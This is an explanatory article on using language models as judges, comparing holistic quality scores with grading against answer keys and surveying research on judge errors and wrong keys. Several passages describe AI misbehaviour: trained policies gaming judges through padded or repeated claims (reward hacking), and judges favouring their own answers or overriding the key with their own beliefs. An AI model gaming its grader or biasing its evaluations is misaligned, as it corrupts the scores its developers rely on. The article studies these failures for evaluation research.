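# Grading with an answer key versus scoring overall quality when a language model is the judge

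## Two ways to ask a language model to grade an answer

A judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), is a language model that grades another model's output. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes one or more candidate responses C and returns a result R, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking or a pick of the best. Developers use judges to compare models and to provide feedback for training them.

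A multiple-choice answer doesn't need a judge, because a short program can compare the letter the model picked with the correct one. Most of what people ask chatbots can't be graded this way. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released 80 two-part test questions with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One asks for an engaging travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. A program can check the first letter of each sentence but not whether the post is engaging.

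Older automatic metrics count the words that a response shares with a text written by a person. BLEU does this for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both give low scores to good answers that use different words, and Li and colleagues report that they do poorly on open-ended tasks. Human graders judge such answers better, but they are slow and expensive. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between pairs of responses, its choice matched a human expert's 85% of the time, counting only the cases where both named a winner. Two humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, so people often disagree about which answer is better. Still, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which makes it attractive as a judge.

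One way to grade an answer with a language model is to ask the model how good the answer is. The other is to give the model a reference answer and ask what the two answers have in common.

### Asking how good the answer is

Holistic scoring means asking the judge for one overall verdict on quality, with no reference answer in the prompt. The verdict can be a number:

> Here are a question and a response. Rate the overall quality of the response from 1 to 10. Reply with the number only.

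Or it can be a choice:

> Here are a question and two responses, A and B. Which response is better? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

An overall quality score combines several qualities into one number. The default instructions of Zheng and colleagues list six things for the judge to weigh. Accuracy is one of them, but a wrong answer can still do well on others, such as depth, creativity and level of detail. A reader therefore can't tell from a score of 7 whether the response was correct but dull or wrong but vivid.

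The score can also vary when the same judge grades the same response again. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with some randomness in the judge's word choice. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score in 70 to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40 to 50%. Turning off the randomness makes the score repeatable, but scores still bunch near the top of the scale. Each prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in about 42.5%. Moving to a scale of 1 to 10 cut the ties to about 27% of pairs.

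Showing the judge both responses at once helps with ties, but the verdict can then depend on which response comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers, which are hard to judge, and got the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. They propose running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

### Asking whether the answer matches a key

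In reference-based grading the judge also receives an answer key and has to report whether, or how far, the response agrees with it. The key is a reference answer, or a list of claims drawn from one, that the judge treats as correct. Some evaluators build theirs out of nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain. The simplest version is a yes-or-no match:

> Here are a question, a reference answer and a response. Treat the reference answer as correct. Does the response give the same answer? Reply "yes" or "no".

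A graded match allows for partial agreement:

> Treat the reference answer as correct. How much of it does the response get right, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything)? Ignore style and length.

And a claim-by-claim check breaks the comparison into small pieces:

> Here are a text and a single claim. Would anyone who accepts the text have to accept the claim? Reply "yes" or "no".

The yes-or-no match suits questions with one short answer, such as a date or a sum. A graded match uses a scale again, which probably brings back some of the problems scales cause, but the scale now measures only agreement with the answer key. The claim-by-claim check suits long answers that are partly right and partly wrong, and it requires asking the judge many small questions instead of one.

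All of these need somebody to write the key. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) say that many metrics do without one because references are expensive to produce and, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it isn't clear what the reference should be. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one question, takes less work to write than a full answer, and developers often use rubrics in training.

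### Claims, entailment and the two directions of the check

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. "The plant closed at 4 a.m. because its main pump failed" contains at least two claims, one about the closing time and one about the pump, and arguably a third, that the failure caused the closure. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim, even if the two are worded differently. "Neither pump was running" entails "the backup pump was not running", but it doesn't entail "the backup pump was old", even if that is true.

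A person or, more often, a model has to split the text into claims before anyone can check them. This step works fairly well. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the source text entailed 99% of the claims extracted by the two best methods. That figure shows how rarely the methods made up or distorted claims. It doesn't measure omissions, so an extractor that skipped half the text could also score 99%.

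Once the key and the response are both split into claims, a grader can check entailment in both directions. Claim recall is the share of the key's claims that the response entails, and claim precision is the share of the response's claims that the key entails.

> claim recall = (key claims that the response entails) ÷ (all claims in the key)
>
> claim precision = (response claims that the key entails) ÷ (all claims in the response)

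Recall falls when the response leaves things out. Precision falls when it contains things that the key doesn't back up. The two top lines count different objects, key claims in one case and response claims in the other, so they needn't be equal: one dense sentence in a response can entail two claims in the key. To get a single number, evaluators usually take the harmonic mean, which goes by the name F1:

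> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a response can't make up for terrible precision with perfect recall.

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions to evaluate programs that look up documents before they answer. Llama 3 70B both extracted the claims and checked them. Two annotators compared 280 pairs of responses, and the team reports that its metrics matched the annotators' preferences more closely than rival metrics did. However, the answer keys were partly machine-written, because the original datasets for six of the ten subject areas held only short answers, which GPT-4 expanded into long ones.

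### One key and three responses

An invented example is the question "What happened at the Northfield water plant on 3 March?" The answer key contains four claims from the plant's incident report.

- The main pump failed.
- The backup pump had been out of service since January.
- Operators shut the plant down at 4 a.m.
- No untreated water reached homes.

Response A gives the pump failure, the missing backup and the time of the shutdown in three plain sentences, but leaves out the point about untreated water. Response B is fluent and well organised and makes ten claims. It gives the correct time of the shutdown, but attributes the shutdown to hackers who broke into the control system and describes in some detail how the city dealt with them. Response C makes twenty claims, including all four in the answer key. The other sixteen are about the plant's age, its capacity, the weather that night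 and earlier faults.

| Response | Claims made | Claims that match the key | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

F1 ranks A first, C second and B a distant last. A holistic judge could easily rank them differently. Its prompt doesn't include the incident report, so it can't check whether a pump or a hacker closed the plant, and the qualities it can assess (depth, detail, organisation) favour the two longer responses. It could plausibly rank them C, B, A, or B, C, A if it penalised C for rambling. It might also mark B down if the hacking claim seemed implausible.

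F1's score for C isn't obviously right, however. When each match pairs one response claim with one key claim, the formula reduces to twice the number of matches, divided by the number of key claims plus the number of response claims. That gives 6/7 (0.86) for A, 2/14 (0.14) for B and 8/24 (0.33) for C. Every unmatched claim in a response adds one to the denominator, so C would have scored 0.89 with one extra claim, which is higher than A, but 0.80 with two, which is lower. The single sentence "The main pump failed" scores 2/5 (0.40), higher than C, even though C contains the entire answer. Someone who wanted to know what happened at the plant would surely prefer C, though someone paying a person to read the answers might not.

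The calculation also leaves open whether C's sixteen extra claims are true. The key doesn't entail them because whoever wrote the incident report had no reason to mention the weather. Claim precision measures agreement with the key, so it can differ from accuracy when the key is incomplete. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing the claims in AI-written answers about research papers, reports an example. Its method splits text into finer claims than the available reference sets do, so a valid claim may match nothing in the set. The researchers therefore expected their precision score to be too low.

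How often grading with a key penalizes true claims missing from the key depends on the question. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents a question from a published machine-learning paper, withheld the paper's method and conclusion, and scored the agents' conclusions against the paper's findings. The best agent, in runs mostly from August 2025, averaged 52.1% precision, 48.3% recall and an F1 of 46.7%. The team then sorted the claims that did not match the key. Depending on the agent, 76.4 to 95.0% of them either contradicted the paper's finding or had nothing to do with the question, and only 4.5 to 10.9% were plausible alternative findings, so the low precision was mostly deserved. But a narrow question with a measured result leaves much less room for additional true claims than an open one such as "what happened at the plant?"

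One fairer way to grade C is to check its claims against more than the key. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) computes recall against a list of reference facts and precision against all the evidence that a search finds. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's longer answers still had much lower precision (28.6% against 38.6%), with only slightly higher recall (44.4% against 42.6%). However, a claim can be marked "not supported" in this setup simply because the search missed the right page.

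Another way is to give the judge a third label, for contradictions. A check with only "entailed" and "not entailed" treats the claim about hackers, which contradicts the key, the same as the claim about the weather, which is neutral. Some systems do label contradictions separately, but the label can be unreliable. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) reports a test of RefChecker, the open-source framework that Ru and colleagues used, on two sets of legal questions. Its F1 at spotting contradictions was 4.4% on questions about EU data protection law and 28.1% on civil law. It missed many real contradictions and flagged others where there were none. Law may be unusually hard, but with scores this low it would be unwise to penalise a response on that label alone.

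### Grading errors and gaming

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is giving credit to a response or claim that doesn't deserve it, and a false negative is withholding credit that is deserved. (Papers on claim matching, including the one by Wang and colleagues, also use "false positive" for a claim that matches nothing in the key. In that usage the mistake is the tested model's, and the judge may have graded correctly.) The two methods tend to produce different mistakes. A holistic judge that accepts the story about the hackers as true commits a false positive. A judge that penalizes C for its true extra claims because the key doesn't mention them commits sixteen false negatives.

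A judge's random mistakes mostly add noise. Predictable mistakes are worse because a model can game them, which means raising its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training. The model being trained, called the policy, can do this without intending to. Training makes whatever scores well more common, so if padded answers score well, the policy will produce more of them.

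To test padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten, with every point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, acting as judges, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time, so the weakness depends a great deal on the judge, and all three models are now very old.

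Repeating a list doesn't raise claim recall, because saying a thing twice doesn't cover any more of the key. But every extra guess might match a claim in the key and none can lower the score, so a policy trained on recall alone should drift towards Response C and well beyond it. Precision alone rewards saying too little, because one safe sentence scores 1.00. F1 blocks both strategies but not all others. For instance, if the extractor doesn't remove duplicates, a response can raise its precision by repeating the claims that match.

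### Where the two approaches come from

The case against grading without a reference is older than the prompts above. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) made it about automatic metrics for translation and summarisation. They point out that a model that generates text amounts to a function that scores a possible output *y* for an input *x*, together with a search for the output that scores highest. A metric without a reference is also a function of only *x* and *y*, so it is itself a generation model, and grading with it means using one model to evaluate another. Anyone can search for the output that the metric scores highest at the moment of answering, because the search needs nothing that the answering model lacks. A metric with a reference also takes the reference *y\**, which the answering model doesn't have.

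They then used simple search methods to find outputs that scored highly on three metrics that don't use references. For one of these, the translation metric COMET-QE, they generated several translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest score. This reached 0.478 on German to English, where the best entry in a 2019 competition had scored 0.347. Metrics that do use references often rated the outputs of these searches as average or worse. Another of the three, Prism-src, gave a better score to a translation in which a man "has only one powerful cat" than to the human version, in which he has a hangover (the German word *Kater* means both). The team also compared each system's output with the output that the metric scored highest. The more similar the two were, the higher the metric tended to score the system, with average correlations of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 for the three metrics.

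The argument has limits, several of which Deutsch and colleagues concede. They used reference-based metrics to decide which outputs were bad, which makes the test a little circular; human graders would have been better. They accept that a reference adds nothing for some qualities, such as fluency, and mention that reference-free metrics had done better than reference-based ones in some evaluations. None of their three metrics was a general-purpose language model following a grading prompt. The logic seems to carry over to a holistic judge, which also sees only the question and the response, although a strong judge may have fewer weaknesses to exploit. The argument also applies to the point when the model answers. In training, the policy gets feedback from scores that the judge produced using the key, so hiding the key from the policy protects it much less.

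A year later, Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided judging as a way of prompting a language model, because GPT-4 was bad at grading maths problems that it could solve. In one of their examples, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90, and the two responses give the total as $115 and $295. As judge, GPT-4 wrote out the sum, got $295 and declared the second response correct. When they gave it the problem by itself, it answered $280. The wrong answers in the prompt had apparently misled it.

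"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tests two ways to stop GPT-4 from accepting wrong answers to maths questions. GPT-4 compared two responses to each of ten questions, in both orders, for twenty verdicts in all. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced that to 6, but it often copied the responses' mistakes into its own solution. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate session, without seeing the responses, and that solution was added to the grading prompt as the reference answer.

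GPT-4, the judge in this experiment, wrote the reference itself, so the reference added no knowledge that GPT-4 didn't already have. Deutsch and colleagues would call this a pseudo-reference. GPT-4 also still had to choose the better response, considering both correctness and helpfulness, so it was judging overall quality with the help of a key, not just checking for agreement with it. The twenty verdicts count only false positives, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored perfectly.

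## What the judge knows and what the answer key says

GPT-4's own answer key helped in the maths experiment by Zheng and colleagues because GPT-4 could usually solve the problems. Judges also have to grade questions they can't solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly judges do on those questions and how much a key written by a person helps.

### Grading questions that the judge can't answer

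The experiment used 200 questions. Forty were the maths and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' test set. The other 160 were new, covered business and finance, and took about an hour each to create. One of these asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. Every question has a clearly right answer and a reference solution. People wrote the solutions to the new questions from scratch and corrected those for the forty older questions by hand.

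Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three analysts with degrees in finance marked each response as correct or incorrect, and a single wrong part made the whole response incorrect. They had the reference solution and could look things up, but could not ask a chatbot. The analysts reached no clear verdict in 13% of cases, and the team dropped those.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In single grading, the judge had to say whether one response was correct. In pairwise grading, it saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to pick the more correct one. Each judge worked with no key, with a key it had written itself, and with the human key. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well the verdicts matched the analysts' labels with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

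> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters when most answers are wrong. If 80% of responses are wrong, a judge that rejects everything matches the labels 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

The table gives kappa for single grading, first on all questions and then on the questions that the judge itself had answered incorrectly.

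| Judge | All: no key | All: own key | All: human key | Got wrong: no key | Got wrong: own key | Got wrong: human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

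Without a key, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest. Some of that drop could come from how kappa is calculated. Questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are probably hard for the other models too, so most responses to them are wrong. That makes chance agreement high, and each grading mistake then lowers kappa more. But the human key raised kappa to 0.67 on those same responses, so the calculation can't explain most of the drop. Pairwise grading avoids the problem because every pair contains one correct response, and GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.51 to 0.28.

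The likely explanation is that a judge without a key has to work out the right answer before comparing the response with it, and the comparison is worthless if that answer is wrong. With a human key, the judge only has to compare. A key the judge wrote itself should therefore help only if the judge got the answer right. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o's own key raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on those it couldn't. The second change is within the margin of error, though all five judges moved in the same direction. In single grading, a judge's own key mostly helped a little even on questions it had got wrong, so a wrong key doesn't always do harm.

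A judge that can answer 90% of a test's questions will look reliable on average but be nearly useless on the other 10%, which are the questions most likely to separate the best models from the rest.

In single grading, a small judge with a good key can beat a much stronger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, reached 0.63 with human keys, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with keys it had written itself. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o did better with its own keys (0.64) than Qwen did with human keys (0.56), but GPT-4o reached only 0.47 with no key.

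The benefit of the human key may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the analysts who produced the labels saw the same reference solutions that the judges later received. If a solution contained an error, the analysts and the judge might well have made the same mistake and counted as agreeing. The team checked each finance solution at least twice, so this probably didn't happen often.

A model's solution could also serve as the key. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own checked solutions gave a kappa of 0.61, against 0.69 for the human keys, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Checking a model's solution is usually cheaper than writing one. Krumdick and colleagues warn, however, that a judge that writes the key can become more lenient towards its own answers. On average, the judges passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and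 the human key narrowed the gap.

Badshah and Sajjad had already noticed the same thing on a smaller scale in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024). Models that had failed to answer a question still graded other answers to it accurately once they had the reference. Badshah and Sajjad also saw no significant sign of models favouring their own answers, which they attributed to the reference.

### Generous judges and strict ones

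Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges that don't know the answer mostly accept whatever sounds right instead of rejecting everything they can't confirm. Working in three languages, they first tested what each judge knew about the task it was grading. Then they varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where in the prompt it appeared.

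Without a reference, the judges tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding one flipped as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings. That is the highest figure, not a typical one, but a judge whose verdicts change that often can't have had much basis for the first ones. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, but when Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the changes with human annotations, they found that people generally agreed with the changes. They advise grading a sample with references first, and using the judge without references only if the two sets of verdicts are close.

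Ratings may be generous partly because answers are graded one at a time. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this explanation for high ratings, since most responses look strong in isolation. A reader who doesn't know the right answer may not notice that a fluent one is wrong.

A stronger model makes different mistakes. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, as a judge of answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many ask for something that no single paper contains, such as the median efficiency of all the cells made in a certain way. A program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

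| Judge | Information given | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved passages | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | nothing extra | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | nothing extra | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
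| Qwen3-8B | nothing extra | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Both small judges with the key agreed with the labels better than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. This repeats the result of Krumdick and colleagues, but with a far better model judging without a key. Without a key, Claude Opus 5.5 was strict, rejecting almost a third of the correct answers, while Qwen3-8B accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Not all judges are too generous, though many are.

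Summary figures would have hidden much of this. Without the key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the labels on 84.9% of answers, but rejecting every answer would have scored 79.6%. It also put the systems' overall accuracy at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, because the wrong answers it accepted and the right answers it rejected largely cancelled out. They didn't cancel out for the one system of the six that could run queries on the database, whose answers looked authoritative even when the query was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and put its accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. The two small judges did worse. Without the key, both ranked first a system that looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time.

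The near-perfect kappa with the key is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from applying the key and a tolerance rule (within 1% for some questions, 5% for others), and the judge received both. It shows that Claude Opus 5.5 can find a number in a paragraph and compare it with another number. A judge with a key should be able to do that, but it takes some ability, since the small models were clearly worse at it. Krumdick and colleagues also found this when they replaced the judge with automatic measures of similarity to the human key. The best measure reached a pairwise kappa of 0.38, while the worst judge reached 0.50.

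Giving the judge source material instead of a key barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, because eight passages can't establish the median of several hundred papers. When the material contains the answer, it can help a lot. In a question-answering test with 500 pairs, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.645 with nothing extra, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The last figure is high partly because a correct answer in that test repeats the reference.

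### When the judge disagrees with the key

All of this assumes that a judge with a key will use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the key's answer with a different one and checking whether judges still graded by the key.

The questions came from four existing sets. Each had its original answer and a swapped one, plus a full-sentence response to match each answer. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original answer is Shere Khan and the swapped answer is Bing Russell, an American actor. Each question therefore has four combinations of key and response. A judge that grades by the key should accept "Shere Khan" under the original key and "Bing Russell" under the swapped one, and reject the other two combinations.

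The measure is the difference between two accuracies, which Lee and colleagues call the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

> gap = accuracy under the original key − accuracy under the swapped key

Each accuracy averages over both responses, so a judge that accepts or rejects everything scores 50%. A gap near zero means the judge follows both keys equally well. "Correct" here means matching the key, even if the key is wrong.

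There were two main kinds of swap. A random swap replaced the original answer with another of the same type from the same set, such as one person's name with another's, and often produced nonsense like "Bing Russell". For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of the original "volcanoes". The team kept only swaps that contradicted what the judges believed.

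They tested thirteen judges. The following figures are for SciQ, a set of science questions, where the gaps were largest.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, random swap | Gap, random swap | Gap, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
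| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the swapped key. It accepted only 14% of them, even though the task was little more than checking whether two names were the same. Some other judges accepted answers they should have rejected. The 4-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3 accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the swapped key, but also about three quarters of the true answers that contradicted the key.

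Lee and colleagues describe the failure as a fundamental limitation of current judges, which seems too strong given their results. GPT-5's largest gap on the four sets was 2.8 points. Bigger models within a family weren't reliably better, but the thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before they answer, usually had much smaller gaps than the ordinary versions. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may well match or beat it, but that isn't a safe assumption for the small, cheap models that often serve as judges.

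Not every form of reasoning helps. When the team asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before the verdict, its gap on SciQ shrank slightly for plausible swaps, from 22.0 to 17.8, but grew for random ones, from 48.7 to 66.2. They read fifty transcripts of random swaps where the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all fifty, the judge used its own knowledge to argue against the key. Telling GPT-4o to grade only by the key reduced its gap but didn't eliminate it.

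Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges were just bad at handling an altered key. They took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original key and swapped in the judge's answer. The gap nearly vanished, so judges can evidently grade by a replaced key when they agree with it. The team concludes that the conflict between the key and the judge's beliefs causes the failure.

That conclusion is probably right, but the control is less clean than it looks. On these questions, it was the original key that contradicted the judge. A judge that always sided with its own beliefs would have done badly with the original key and well with the swapped one, making the gap clearly negative. The gap was about zero, so the judge did about equally well with both keys. This may be because a judge tends to be unsure about questions it gets wrong and so readily follows the key. It may also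 be because some of its answers hardly differed from the key. In one example, the original answer is "separationism" and GPT-4o's is "secularism".

Other results fit the idea that the size of the gap depends on how strongly the judge holds its belief. Gaps were larger when the swapped-in name was famous than when it was obscure. They were small for facts that change quickly, where a judge has reason to doubt its memory, and larger for facts that never change.

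### How often answer keys are wrong

A judge that ignores the answer key causes problems if the key is right, but keys vary a lot in accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 maths and reasoning keys that GPT-4 had written for Zheng and colleagues' test and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 lost a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 0 and that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3. If all 15 keys had wrong final answers and a judge followed every key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 62.5%.

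Experts make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

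The 42% figure covers more than wrong answers. The wiki systems-analysis.ru also lists changes to the problem statements and to the way answers are checked, and a badly worded problem can still have a correct answer to the question its author meant to ask. FrontierMath checks submitted answers with a program instead of a judge, so the grading could not have caught a bad key. The marketing firm Digital Applied, in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that all models' scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same. It isn't a strong source, but the pattern is what one would expect if the errors had lowered every model's score.

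Computed answer keys also contain errors. Han and colleagues found 13 suspicious records in their database. At least seven came from papers on cells for indoor or dim light, whose efficiencies aren't comparable with ordinary measurements. Six of the 755 answers depended on the 13 records, and leaving them out didn't change the ranking of the systems under any judge.

Perhaps more often, a key is right but incomplete, listing one acceptable answer and leaving out others. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that graded by the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper also examines 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while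 judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. This comparison favors retrieved facts because it includes only answers that the references wrongly marked as incorrect. Still, the paper's practical rule seems sound. It is to trust a match with the key and look for independent facts when there is no match.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same imbalance in questions about statutes, where the key was an official answer. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which amounted to 15% of the answers that people thought were correct. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the key but less specific, so the judge was partly at fault. The problem is much worse in tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarising.

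### Obeying, overruling and flagging

Researchers don't agree on what a judge should do with a wrong key. Lee and colleagues count departing from the key as a failure. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) defines a "reference-follow rate", the share of wrong reference labels that a judge repeats, and treats a rate of zero as ideal.

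The case for letting the judge overrule the key is that wrong keys make its grading worse. Krumdick and colleagues edited their human keys so that the final answers were wrong but the style stayed the same. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.21 with these keys, compared with 0.46 with no key and 0.50 with a key from a different question. The judges mostly followed the wrong key and rejected correct responses, though in a few cases a judge identified the error and graded correctly.

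This looks like the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found, but the wrong keys differed in how believable they were. A worked finance solution with one bad step is easier to believe than "Bing Russell". Judges thus seem to overrule a key most readily when its error is so blatant that a person skimming the keys would also catch it, and to follow the key when the error is subtle. If so, letting the judge overrule the key gives less protection against wrong keys than one would hope.

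Whether overruling helps on balance depends on who is right more often. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A judge that would answer 70% of the questions correctly, with its mistakes unrelated to the key's, disagrees with the key in three situations:

| Situation | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key right, judge wrong | 285 |
| Key wrong, judge right | 35 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 15 |

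If the judge always followed its own answer, it would correct the key on 35 questions and wrongly overrule it on 285. A judge that was right on 98% of questions would correct 49 and wrongly overrule 19. In this simple model, overruling helps only if the judge is more accurate than the key. A judge that overruled only when it was very confident would do better than this, but the results with GPT-4o and random swaps show that confident judges also overrule the key when told to grade by it. Overruling makes no sense when the judge can't know the answer, as with the questions about solar cells or events after its training.

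Another argument for having the judge follow the key is that a wrong key applies the same error to every model under test, and anyone who finds the error can fix the key and grade again. A judge that overrules the key when it disagrees favours models that tend to agree with it, and the score doesn't show which questions it overruled. This is a practical concern because judges are lenient towards their own answers. However, wrong keys lower the best models' scores the most, because those models would have got the question right.

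Much of the conflict goes away if the judge grades strictly by the key and separately flags suspected errors in it, with reasons. The verdicts would stay predictable, and a person could look into the flags. In the example above, the judge that was right 70% of the time would flag 335 questions, including all 50 with wrong keys. Letting that judge overrule the key would wreck the scores, but its flags could cut the reviewer's work by two thirds. It would miss any error it shared with the key, and models share enough mistakes that this would surely happen sometimes, especially if a similar model wrote the key.

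Epoch AI divided the work similarly when it corrected FrontierMath. An AI-assisted review flagged problems, and people checked them before anything changed. The answers of the models under test can also reveal a bad key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge of how written language works, told its judges never to accept synonyms. It found that some keys were missing valid answers after many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. If several strong models agree with each other and disagree with the key, the key is worth checking.

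Lee and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asks for both a verdict and a flag, so we don't yet know whether judges can keep the two separate. Their transcripts give some reason to doubt it, since GPT-4o changed correct verdicts to incorrect ones when it could reason about the key. Asking about the key in a separate call, after the verdict, would be a simple precaution.

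## Training a model against a general score, a reference answer and a rubric

A judge's mistakes distort the ranking when it compares finished models, but when its scores are the reward in training, the model being trained (the policy) also learns from those mistakes. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

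### Why an answer key should be harder to game

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

> score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge consistently rewards other than quality, such as length or a flattering tone, and noise is random error. Reward hacking then means that training raises average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

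Suppose a judge adds half a point whenever a response ends with a claim that it is thorough. The policy can add that claim to any response, but raising true quality by half a point takes something different for every question. Training tends to increase whichever part of the score is easier to raise, which is often the judge's bias.

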